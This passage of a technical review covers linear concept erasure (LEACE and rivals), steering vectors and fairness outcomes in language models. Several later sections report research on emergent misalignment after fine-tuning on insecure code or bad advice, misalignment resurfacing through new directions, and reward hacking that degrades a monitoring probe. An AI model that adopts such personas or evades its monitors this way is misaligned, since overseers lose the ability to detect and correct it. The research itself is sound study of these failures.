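1. **Whiten.** Subtract m and multiply by W = (Σ_hh^½)⁺, where Σ_hh is the covariance matrix of h and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. The resulting numbers are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
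2. **Project.** Multiply by Q, the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_hz. This isolates the part of the whitened vector that covaries with z.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by W⁺ to return to the original coordinates, and subtract the result from h.

We can see why this is the smallest edit by rotating the whitened vector so that only its first few numbers covary with z. Each number in h, measured from its average, is a weighted sum of the whitened numbers. Each edited number is also a weighted sum of them, but the first few must have zero weight. Because the whitened numbers are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared difference between an original number and its edited version is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. That sum is smallest when the edit sets the first few weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

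This argument holds for each number in h separately, so the same eraser is optimal even if a user gives some numbers more weight than others, or measures distance in units that account for how the numbers vary.

### Why the best projection is oblique

Suppose h has two numbers, a and b, and two equally large groups have averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Over everyone together, a and b each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1:

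Σ_hh = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The group averages differ only in a, so P must send (1, 0) to zero. Any such P computes both edited numbers from b alone, as (pb, qb). The mean squared change is

mean of (a − pb)² + mean of (b − qb)²

The second part is zero if q = 1. The first part is 2 − 2p + 2p², which has a minimum of 1.5 at p = ½. LEACE therefore sends (a, b) to (b/2, b), with a mean squared change of 1.5, compared with 2 for an orthogonal projection, which sends it to (0, b).

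For a person with h = (3, 2), the orthogonal projection gives (0, 2) and LEACE gives (1, 2). Both methods delete the original value of a, but LEACE replaces it with the best linear guess from b, since people with a high b tend to have a high a. This guess can't restore the difference between the groups, because both groups have the same average b.

Earlier researchers had preferred orthogonal projections because these move each vector to the nearest point in the remaining space, but they are the best choice only when that space is given. Here the condition on P fixes which directions it must delete, but not where the results must lie. LEACE chooses the line (b/2, b) instead of the line (0, b) and moves vectors onto it at an angle, so the projection is called oblique.

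For two groups and an invertible covariance matrix, the formula simplifies in a way that shows how LEACE is related to the earlier methods. Let w = Σ_hh⁻¹δ, which is, up to scale, the weight vector of a least-squares classifier for z. Then

r(h) = h − (w·(h − m) / w·δ) δ

So LEACE uses the classifier's weights to measure how much to subtract, but subtracts it along the difference between the group averages. Mean projection uses the difference for both purposes, and INLP uses the classifier's weights for both. In the example, δ points along (1, 0) and w along (2, −1):

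| Method | Measures along | Subtracts along | (a, b) becomes | Mean squared change | Group averages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, b) | 2 | Equal |
| INLP, one round | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | ((a + 2b)/5, (2a + 4b)/5) | 1.2 | (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4) |
| INLP, two rounds | – | – | (0, 0) | 4 | Equal |
| LEACE | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (b/2, b) | 1.5 | Equal |

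The first round of INLP makes a smaller change than LEACE but doesn't equalise the averages. The second round equalises them by deleting everything that is left.

The smaller edit matters when the rest of the model stays as it is, as when a researcher erases a concept to find out whether a finished model uses it. The remaining weights were trained on vectors in which a and b rise together, and (b/2, b) preserves more of that pattern than (0, b). An employer who retrains the last layer gains little from the smaller edit, because both vectors contain the same information and a new linear classifier can adjust its weights to either.

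A drawback of oblique projections is that they can make a vector longer. For example, LEACE turns (0, 2) into (1, 2). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE in every layer of a language model, the vectors sometimes grew until the calculation failed. They solved this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection just enough to stop the growth. Both projections satisfy PΣ_hz = 0, so any weighted average of them does too, and the mixture still guards z.

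The edit can be even smaller if each person's z is available when the eraser is applied. The eraser can then shift each group so that its average matches the overall average. In the example, it subtracts 1 from a for everyone in the first group and adds 1 for everyone in the second, so the mean squared change is only 1. However, like the 2013 encoder, this method requires every new person's group label. Standard LEACE needs labels for z only to compute the formula. It also works when z is continuous, such as age, though the guarantee then covers only predictors trained with squared error.

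### LEACE, R-LACE and INLP on BERT

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies, with gender as the concept to erase from the last-layer vectors of a frozen BERT. They measured how well logistic regression could predict gender after the edit and how far the edit moved the vectors on average. They ran INLP and R-LACE with eight settings each, removing between 1 and 100 directions.

LEACE removed one direction and was the only method to reduce gender-prediction accuracy to chance. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE also moved the vectors only slightly and was about a hundred times faster, since it needs only averages, covariances and some matrix algebra.

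A classifier already trained to predict professions scored 79.3% on the original vectors and 77.3% on the edited ones. Retraining it on the edited vectors raised the latter score to 78.1%. The TPR gap also shrank, but by much less after retraining.

The difference in dimensions removed is larger when z has many values. With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. The comparison did not include R-LACE, whose published formulation covers only a binary z.

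The erasure is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. The group averages for new people will differ slightly, and by more if the fitting sample was small or the new people come from a different population.

### The parity term of 2013

The first of the three conditions was already in the loss function that Zemel and colleagues used in 2013. When their parity term, L_z, is zero, both groups have the same average vector of prototype assignments, so by the theorem the assignments linearly guard z. *LEACE* does not cite the 2013 paper, although Kleindessner and colleagues credit it with starting research on fair representations.

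Zemel and colleagues had already proved that equal averages lead to equal average predictions. They had not extended this result to an attacker who tries to predict z, or proved the converse, that stopping every linear attacker requires equal averages. The theorem also implies that the linear predictor of z in their experiment had to do badly if L_z was close to zero, so its failure was not separate evidence that z was gone.

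Both methods also use a squared distance to keep h informative. But the 2013 method traded parity against its other goals, whereas LEACE treats equal averages as a fixed requirement and finds the smallest change that meets it. LEACE has an exact solution because it edits finished vectors with a linear function and doesn't use y, so it doesn't have to learn an encoder and a predictor at the same time.

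Both methods equalise average linear scores, but applying a cut-off to those scores can still produce unequal acceptance rates. On the Adult data, Kleindessner and colleagues reduced each person's features to ten numbers and trained a linear classifier to predict income. The gap in positive decisions was 18 percentage points with ordinary PCA and 4 with fair PCA. With one type of non-linear classifier, the gap was 16 points for both kinds of PCA.

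## Erasing and steering inside transformers, 2023–2026

A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most later language models, keeps one vector h for each token, which is a word or part of a word. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Until 2023, researchers usually erased a concept from a single layer, most often the last. If they erase it earlier, the remaining layers may reconstruct it from the neighbouring words.

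### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

Amnesic probing, which erases a concept from a model to see whether the model's predictions get worse, had relied on INLP, which makes large edits. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with LEACE. They erased the tags from one layer at a time, let the later layers run as usual, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most harm when applied at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had only a mild effect before layer 8, and did the most harm at layer 11.

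The smaller edit is more credible, but its peak at layer 11 has two possible explanations. BERT may use parts of speech mainly there, as Belrose and colleagues conclude. Or earlier erasures may do little harm because later layers rebuild the erased information, as Elazar and colleagues had observed after erasing from the first seven layers. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that erasure removed more late in BERT. Erasing negation with LEACE shrank the distance between sentences that differ only in negation by about 3% at layer 3 and 10% at layer 11.

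Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the last-layer experiment with the original controls. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any erasure. The table shows its accuracy after each erasure method and after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | INLP | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
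| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP removed between 240 and 779 directions, while LEACE removed between 12 and 45. With LEACE, erasing the property always did more harm than random removal, and restoring the true labels raised accuracy to about 97% for all three properties. So BERT does seem to use all three, but the effects are much smaller than they had looked. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points in 2020 and by 4 with LEACE. The harm was still concentrated on grammatical words. Accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners but did not fall at all on nouns and verbs.

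### Erasing a concept from every layer

To stop later layers from rebuilding a concept, one has to erase it from those layers too. INLP can't do this, because the damage adds up from layer to layer until the model produces gibberish. LEACE made it practical, and Belrose and colleagues call the procedure concept scrubbing:

1. Run a sample of text through the model as far as the input of the first layer, and fit a LEACE eraser to the vectors there.
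2. Apply the eraser and pass the edited vectors through the layer.
3. Fit the next eraser to the vectors that come out, apply it, and continue in this way to the last layer.

One eraser at the start would not be enough, because later non-linear layers can make z linearly predictable again. In the first section's example, the values of h were −1, −1 and 2 in group A and 1, 1 and −2 in group B. Both groups average 0, so these values linearly guard z. But if the next layer contains a unit that outputs h − 1 when h is above 1 and 0 otherwise, it outputs 0, 0 and 1 for group A and only zeros for group B. The averages now differ, and a linear classifier can use the difference.

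The erasers also have to be fitted in layer order, because each edit changes the input to all later layers. Suppose the group averages at layer 2 differ by (1, 0) in the untouched model, but by (1, 1) once an eraser is running at layer 1. An eraser fitted to the untouched model removes only differences along (1, 0), so part of the new difference remains. Fitting all the erasers separately and then using them together can therefore leave z predictable from the representations.

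Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. They used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test them, all labeled by an automatic tagger. Saving every vector between steps took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing the vectors for each layer avoids that storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

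They scored the models in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store one byte of text after compressing it with the model's predictions. Lower is better. For comparison, the last column gives the score of a predictor that uses only how common each token is, not its context.

| Model | Untouched | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
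| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing part of speech made every model far worse, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They add that they would have overestimated the effect if they had used only SAL. SAL removes the same concept but ignores the correlations between the numbers in h, so it disturbs the input to later layers more.

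The same suspicion applies to LEACE, at least on Pythia, where three of the four scrubbed models predicted text worse than the frequency table did. A model that had lost only its grammar should still be able to use a text's topic to beat raw frequencies. The edits probably add up over the layers until the vectors are unlike any in training. The random control would not detect this, since a few random directions out of thousands carry very little of h. The LLaMA figures are more convincing, because those models stayed well below 2.90. Belrose and colleagues themselves wanted tests that used much narrower concepts and measured behaviour instead of overall prediction.

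### From removing a concept to setting it

Even perfect erasure is the wrong edit for some purposes. Erasing toxicity from a chatbot's vectors leaves the model unable to distinguish toxic text from harmless text, and it may then write more toxic text. The developer instead wants every vector to look like one from harmless text.

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, worked out the smallest edits that do this. Call the unwanted value of z the source and the wanted value the target, with average vectors μ_s and μ_t. The edit leaves target vectors alone and may apply any affine map (a matrix plus a constant) to source vectors. If the only requirement is that both groups end up with the same average, the map that changes h least is a plain shift:

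h_new = h + μ_t − μ_s

Researchers were already adding such "steering vectors" to running models because it worked. This result gave a justification for the practice, based on the same condition of equal averages as *LEACE*.

Erasure and steering are in fact the same formula with a different destination. If z is known for each input, both can be written as

h_new = h − μ_z + m*

where μ_z is the average of the input's own group. Erasure sets m* to the overall average, so the groups meet in the middle. Steering sets m* to μ_t, so the source group travels the whole way and the target group stays put. In the earlier example with two equally large groups averaging (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a person in the first group with h = (2, 1) moves to (1, 1) under erasure and to (0, 1) under steering. The mean squared change over everyone is 1 for erasure and 2 for steering. Either way a linear classifier can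 no longer predict z.

The parallel is exact only for the version of erasure that uses each input's z. Ordinary LEACE needs no labels once it is fitted, but steering always requires knowing which inputs to move. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues determined this with a small neural network that identified gender correctly 96.8% of the time.

### Matching the spread as well

A shift changes a group's average but nothing else about its distribution. In a hypothetical example from Feldman and colleagues, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. If the women's scores are shifted to match the men's average, a woman who scored 750 gets 600. That is four standard deviations above the men's average, so anyone who sees the score can guess that it belongs to a woman.

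Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second map that also matches the covariances, Σ_s and Σ_t:

h_new = W(h − μ_s) + μ_t

W = Σ_s^(−½) (Σ_s^½ Σ_t Σ_s^½)^½ Σ_s^(−½)

For a single number, W is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. The woman's 200 points above average become 100, so she gets 500, the score of a man at the same rank. The matrix does the same for many correlated numbers at once. If both groups are normally distributed, this map turns one distribution into the other while moving the vectors as little as possible on average, and the result contains no information about z. Real vectors aren't normally distributed, so this is an approximation. Simai and colleagues later replaced the affine map with a conditional autoencoder.

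The second map also partly addresses Gonen and Goldberg's complaint that words with the same gender leaning remain neighbours after debiasing. Singh and colleagues prove that, after the map is applied, two vectors from the same group are on average exactly as far apart as two from different groups. They add that this average does not rule out local clusters, but on the biographies about 52% of a vector's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, which is close to chance.

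They tested the maps on Bias in Bios with three encoders, training a new linear classifier to predict profession each time. The table gives the overall TPR gap in percentage points.

| Encoder | Untouched | LEACE | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 15.5 | 13.7 | 14.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-2 | 16.8 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 8.5 |

LEACE and mean matching performed almost the same, as expected, since both enforce the same condition. Matching covariances helped much more on BERT and Llama 2, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. So on these two encoders, much of the information the classifier used to treat women and men differently was in the spread of the vectors.

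To reduce toxicity, Singh and colleagues edited GPT-2's last hidden vector at every generation step, but only when it was closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The share that an automatic rater classed as toxic fell from 25% to 16% when they only shifted the mean, and to 9% when they matched both mean and covariance. The text became somewhat less fluent. Several older methods did better, the best reaching 2%, but they needed further training or extra gradient calculations for each text. Singh and colleagues suspect a mismatch, because they fitted the maps on the last token of finished comments but applied them mid-sentence.

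Steering works on any concept with a measurable average, so people can also misuse it to push a model away from behaviour its developers intended.

### Removing gender without gender labels

All these methods need examples labelled with z, and z and y must not be perfectly correlated in the data. If every nurse in the sample is a woman and every professor a man, the difference between the averages for women and men is also the difference between the averages for nurses and professors, so LEACE will delete both gender and profession.

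Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took on exactly this case. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Instead of labels for z, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's vectors as

h = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + error

Each v_i is a fixed direction called a feature, and f_i measures how active it is. There are 64 times as many features as numbers in h, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active for any one token. People can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most, which is rarely possible with single neurons.

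Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy. Setting every feature to zero in turn would be slow, so they multiply its activation by the gradient of the loss, averaged over ten points between the actual value and zero.
2. Read through the features with large effects and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero whenever the model runs.
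4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same one-sided biographies.

On Pythia 70M, a very small language model, the first step found 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Prediction matches gender | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
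| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After the edit and retraining, it performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though it had never seen that data. Marks and colleagues used gender labels for evaluation and for the comparison methods, but not for SHIFT itself. In the worst of the four groups, choosing features by hand worked better than choosing them with labels.

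This is different from guarding z, because the third column compares the classifier's own output with gender. It doesn't measure whether a fresh attacker could still predict gender from h. One quite possibly could, since the sparse autoencoders leave 1–15% of the variance in h unexplained and any gender information in that remainder stays. SHIFT also replaces the work of labelling people with the work of training autoencoders and reading features. Reading 67 features takes an afternoon, but a larger model with 28 professions might have thousands, and another reader might sort them differently.

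### Projections during fine-tuning

The edits described so far are made after training. *LEACE* ends by suggesting that developers build scrubbing into training, so that a network never learns to use a concept. Belrose and colleagues did not know whether the optimiser would bypass this constraint, for instance by encoding the concept non-linearly.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports an early test with sparse features. Blocking features related to artefacts in the records while fine-tuning a medical language model improved its predictions. Blocking the same number of features related to mortality made its predictions worse, so the gain didn't come from blocking features in general.

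Casademunt and colleagues had proposed a more general method in 2025, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Its purpose is to control what a model generalises from its training data. The researcher first finds directions that stand for an unwanted concept, by principal component analysis or with a sparse autoencoder, and inspects what they represent. As Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inoculation Adapters*, the method then projects these directions out of h at every step of fine-tuning:

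h_new = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the unwanted directions, which are orthonormal. The projection also acts on the gradients, so strengthening the concept can't lower the loss, and the optimiser has to fit the data another way. The developer removes the projection after training, so unlike every eraser described so far, CAFT erases nothing from the finished model.

CAFT's main test was emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), CAFT cut this behaviour about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model.

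In a later comparison by Riché and colleagues, CAFT did worse on average than the best alternatives, though the confidence intervals were wide. The comparison used nine training sets, each teaching one wanted and one unwanted trait, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. Several of the best alternatives do the reverse of CAFT. They induce the unwanted trait during training with a prompt, a steering vector or a small frozen add-on network, so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. They remove the prompt, vector or network afterwards.

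The projection can also remove too much. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, attributing them once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. The differences between the two runs gave a small subspace for the speaker's character. Projecting out that subspace during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, with adherence falling from 0.902 to 0.000. The experiment therefore didn't separate the trained behaviour from the broader misalignment. It also doesn't prove that the projection damages useful skills, since the trained behaviour was itself a kind of misalignment.

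Projecting a direction out during training is also not interchangeable with steering away from it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Nadaf) subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction while training on bad medical advice, and broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. The paper's explanation is that the optimiser learns to compensate for the subtraction, and the compensation remains when the subtraction stops. Each condition was run only once.

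### When the concept comes back

The strongest result on this line so far is *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), which does manage to separate the two lessons. It penalises a few features instead of deleting a subspace. To choose them, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared a normal Llama model of 8 billion parameters with a copy that bad financial advice had made misaligned, and listed the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. They kept 20 that passed a test in both directions: adding the feature made the normal model misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned one behave better. Then they fine-tuned the normal model with the loss

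L = L_task + λ · mean of Σ_k max(0, f_k − f_k⁰)²

Here f_k is the activity of feature k in the model under training, and f_k⁰ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty is zero unless training raises a feature above its original level. The sign is reversed for features that misalignment weakens.

Across six kinds of bad advice, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. The models became incoherent 2.7 percentage points more often, and adherence to the trained task fell by only about 4% in relative terms. The 20 features came from financial advice alone but also worked for health, law, cars and the other subjects. Penalising random features did not work. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better trade-off than four other methods, which did not include CAFT.

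These results came after one pass through the training data. With longer training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To find out how, they froze all the layers after the penalised one. Misalignment still returned, so it did not depend on changes to those layers. Replacing the vectors at the penalised layer with the original model's vectors removed the misalignment, so the signal must already have been present at that layer. A new search there found more features that could steer the behaviour, and penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

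Training had thus produced the same behaviour through other directions, much as Elazar and Goldberg's encoder had kept information that its adversary could not detect in 2018. This did not require the non-linear encoding that Belrose and colleagues had worried about. A fixed list of directions may cover enough of them for one epoch but not for several.

### Concepts that stay readable

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) allow h to encode a concept but train the model not to rely on it. A system that screens CVs, for instance, may represent an applicant's gender as long as its score doesn't depend on it. Their training penalty is the square of the output's sensitivity to changes in h along the concept's direction v. If the output is a linear score w·h, adding v to h changes the score by w·v. The penalty pushes w·v towards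 zero without requiring the component of h along v to shrink.

They tested the penalty on photographs of birds in which the background always predicted the type of bird, the same worst case that Marks and colleagues had set up with nurses and professors. Accuracy in the worst group reached its ceiling. In language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the penalty reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, without changing the training data or reducing general ability.

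Leaving the concept readable is useful here because the person reading h is now the developer, not the untrusted vendor of the 2013 setting. The developer wants a probe to detect when a model is about to do something it shouldn't. Fel and colleagues therefore checked whether probes still worked after training. A newly fitted linear probe could recover the concept in most of their experiments, but the original probe was less reliable. In an experiment on reward hacking, where a model learns to score well on a task without doing it properly, they penalised the probe's score directly. When the optimiser could lower that score by changing h, the hacking stopped but the probe became much worse at detecting it. When the score only affected which answers the model was rewarded for, the probe stayed largely reliable.

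## Whether erasure makes decisions fairer, 2019–2026

Fel and colleagues treat a clean representation and fair decisions as separate goals. The founders of the field had treated a clean representation as a means to fair decisions, assuming that if h contains no trace of z, decisions made from h will be fair. A proof supports this assumption for one definition of fairness but not for others, and experiments with the imperfect erasure that researchers achieve in practice have given mixed results.

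### What follows from independence

If h is independent of z, every decision made from h satisfies statistical parity. Equalized odds is a different matter. Let p be the share of qualified people in a group. The group's acceptance rate is

TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)

where FPR is the false positive rate. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, so the difference between their acceptance rates is

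(TPR − FPR) · (p₁ − p₀)

In the first section's hiring example, 40% of the women and 60% of the men were qualified. A rule that accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in each group satisfies equalized odds, but it accepts 42% of the women and 58% of the men. To satisfy parity as well, it would have to accept unqualified people as often as qualified ones (TPR = FPR). So when y and z are correlated, perfect erasure rules out equalized odds for every useful yes/no decision.

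Equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates, can coexist with parity. With 100 applicants of each gender, an employer could accept all 60 qualified men, all 40 qualified women and 20 unqualified women, so that both groups have a 60% acceptance rate and a 100% true positive rate. But independence doesn't ensure equal true positive rates, so whether erasure shrinks the gap is an empirical question. Lechner and colleagues add that designing a representation for equalized odds requires the true labels y for a sample of people. LEACE doesn't take these labels into account, since it uses only h and z.

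Independence doesn't guarantee fairness to individuals either. McNamara and colleagues note that equal outcomes for groups can conflict with equal treatment of similar people. In Feldman and colleagues' example of repaired test scores, a man who scored 500 gets 625. A woman with the same score would get 437.5, because he was far above his group's average and she was below hers. The repair treats two equally able people very differently if the test measures ability equally well in both groups, but it may be correcting an error if the test underrates men.

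### LEACE and the refitted classifier

Linear erasure equalises only the groups' average scores, so its effect on decisions has to be measured experimentally. The biography experiment in *LEACE* measured both accuracy and the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between groups.

| Vectors | Profession classifier | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Erased | Original | 77.3% | 0.084 |
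| Erased | Refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

With the original classifier, erasure cut the gap by more than half. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors brought back most of the gap.

A refitted classifier can do this because LEACE equalises the average h of women and men across the whole dataset, but not within each profession. Suppose half the women and half the men are nurses, the rest are surgeons, and h contains two numbers after erasure. The first indicates the right profession for 70% of people of either gender. The second is 1 for female nurses, −1 for female surgeons and 0 for all men. Both numbers have the same average for women and men, so h linearly guards gender.

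If the original classifier does not use the second number, it recognises 70% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses. Refitting gives that number a large weight, because the model then classifies every woman correctly and does no worse on men. Accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, but the TPR gap grows from zero to 30 points. Ordinary training rewards accuracy and does not penalise clues that work better for one gender.

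The relevant figure therefore depends on who controls the classifier. An employer who edits the vectors but keeps the existing classifier can expect about 0.084. A vendor who receives the edited vectors will train a new classifier, which makes the benefit much smaller. Singh and colleagues found a similarly modest reduction when they trained new classifiers on LEACE-edited BERT vectors.

### Leakage compared with fair decisions

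Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) directly compared removal with fairness of outcomes in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* They trained models in eight ways on the race-labelled tweets and on Bias in Bios, then measured each model's TPR gap and its leakage, the accuracy of a newly trained non-linear attacker at predicting the protected attribute.

The methods differed in what they tried to change:

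- INLP and an ensemble of three diverse adversaries remove z from h.
- Two new contrastive methods train the encoder to place examples with the same y close together while mixing the groups. One mixes the groups across the whole dataset, for parity, and the other within each value of y, for equal opportunity.
- FairBatch and EOGLB adjust how often, or how heavily, training examples from each group count. They target fair predictions and ignore what h reveals.
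- Gate gives the model z as an extra input and balances the training data.

| Method | Tweets: TPR gap | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: TPR gap | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 87.9% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 14.4 | 86.7% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Diverse adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Contrastive, parity | 11.9 | 54.2% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
| Contrastive, equal opportunity | 15.9 | 80.1% | 14.8 | 84.9% |
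| FairBatch | 9.4 | 88.4% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
| EOGLB | 9.9 | 85.7% | 11.6 | 97.2% |
| Gate | 9.9 | 100.0% | 9.6 | 100.0% |

The correlation between the fairness of representations and the fairness of decisions was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. Shen and colleagues concluded that fair representations do not imply fair decisions.

The correlations are weak evidence. Shen and colleagues computed them by fitting a normal distribution to each method's five runs and drawing 20,000 artificial points per group of methods, which adds no information beyond the original runs. The result also depends on which methods they included, and one of these, Gate, leaks everything by design.

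The individual rows show that removing z isn't necessary for a small TPR gap, since Gate had one of the smallest gaps on both tasks even though h revealed z completely. Whether removal is sufficient is less clear. On the tweets, the only method that brought leakage close to chance also cut the gap from 38.8 to 11.9 points. On the biographies, the same method left gender predictable 76.3% of the time and made the gap slightly larger. Partial removal therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, but no method removed gender from the biographies well enough to test full removal.

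### Bias in embeddings and bias in applications

A related debate concerns stereotypes in word embeddings, which researchers usually measure with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It checks, for example, whether female words are closer on average to family words than to career words, and compares the result with that for male words. Many researchers used WEAT scores to show that a debiasing method worked, assuming that a lower score would mean less biased applications.

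Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, used hundreds of models to test whether bias measured in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems that use them. They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, and made them more or less biased either by changing the mix of stereotyped sentences in the training text or by pulling word vectors together and pushing them apart after training. They then trained a system on each embedding, either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish, and measured the gap in its performance between groups.

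No correlation between WEAT and bias in the application held across all conditions. The clearest was moderate and positive, for pronouns with word2vec, where WEAT and the application test both use common career words, but it disappeared with fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT correlated positively with the gap in recall under one way of changing the embeddings and negatively under the other. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

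Their study is stronger evidence against WEAT than against erasure. They left out methods that project away a gender subspace because they expected these to change WEAT scores only superficially. A low WEAT score also reflects only the words chosen for the test and doesn't mean that z is guarded.

A 2024 re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, partly revised the finding. It took the WEAT words from the application tests so that both measured the same bias. The two measures then had a moderate to high correlation for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the pronoun system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

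Results for language models are similarly inconsistent. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some internal measures correlated strongly with results on Bias in Bios and others much less. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) found no reliable correlation across 19 models, even after correcting for mismatched measures and noisy data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated a test that had shown a strong correlation, but took the internal measurement on a different dataset from the application, and the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025).

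Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked the same question about eight recent language models, using Chilean surnames that suggest social class. When forced to estimate a person's background from a surname, seven models gave elite surnames significantly higher status than common ones, by up to 62 percentage points. In matched decisions about university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, the surname had almost no effect. The strength of a model's association hardly predicted its decision bias, with a correlation of 0.201 across models and 0.065 across pairs of surnames within models. With only eight models and almost no bias in the decisions, the study had little chance of detecting a correlation, but it does show that a model can strongly associate surnames with status without this affecting its decisions.

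### Editing language models that screen applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied erasure to hiring again. They gave language models 111 real IT résumés, varying the name to suggest a Black or white, female or male candidate, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. Since the versions of a résumé differ only in the name, z is unrelated to qualifications, so parity and equalized odds don't conflict, and any gap in interview rates violates both.

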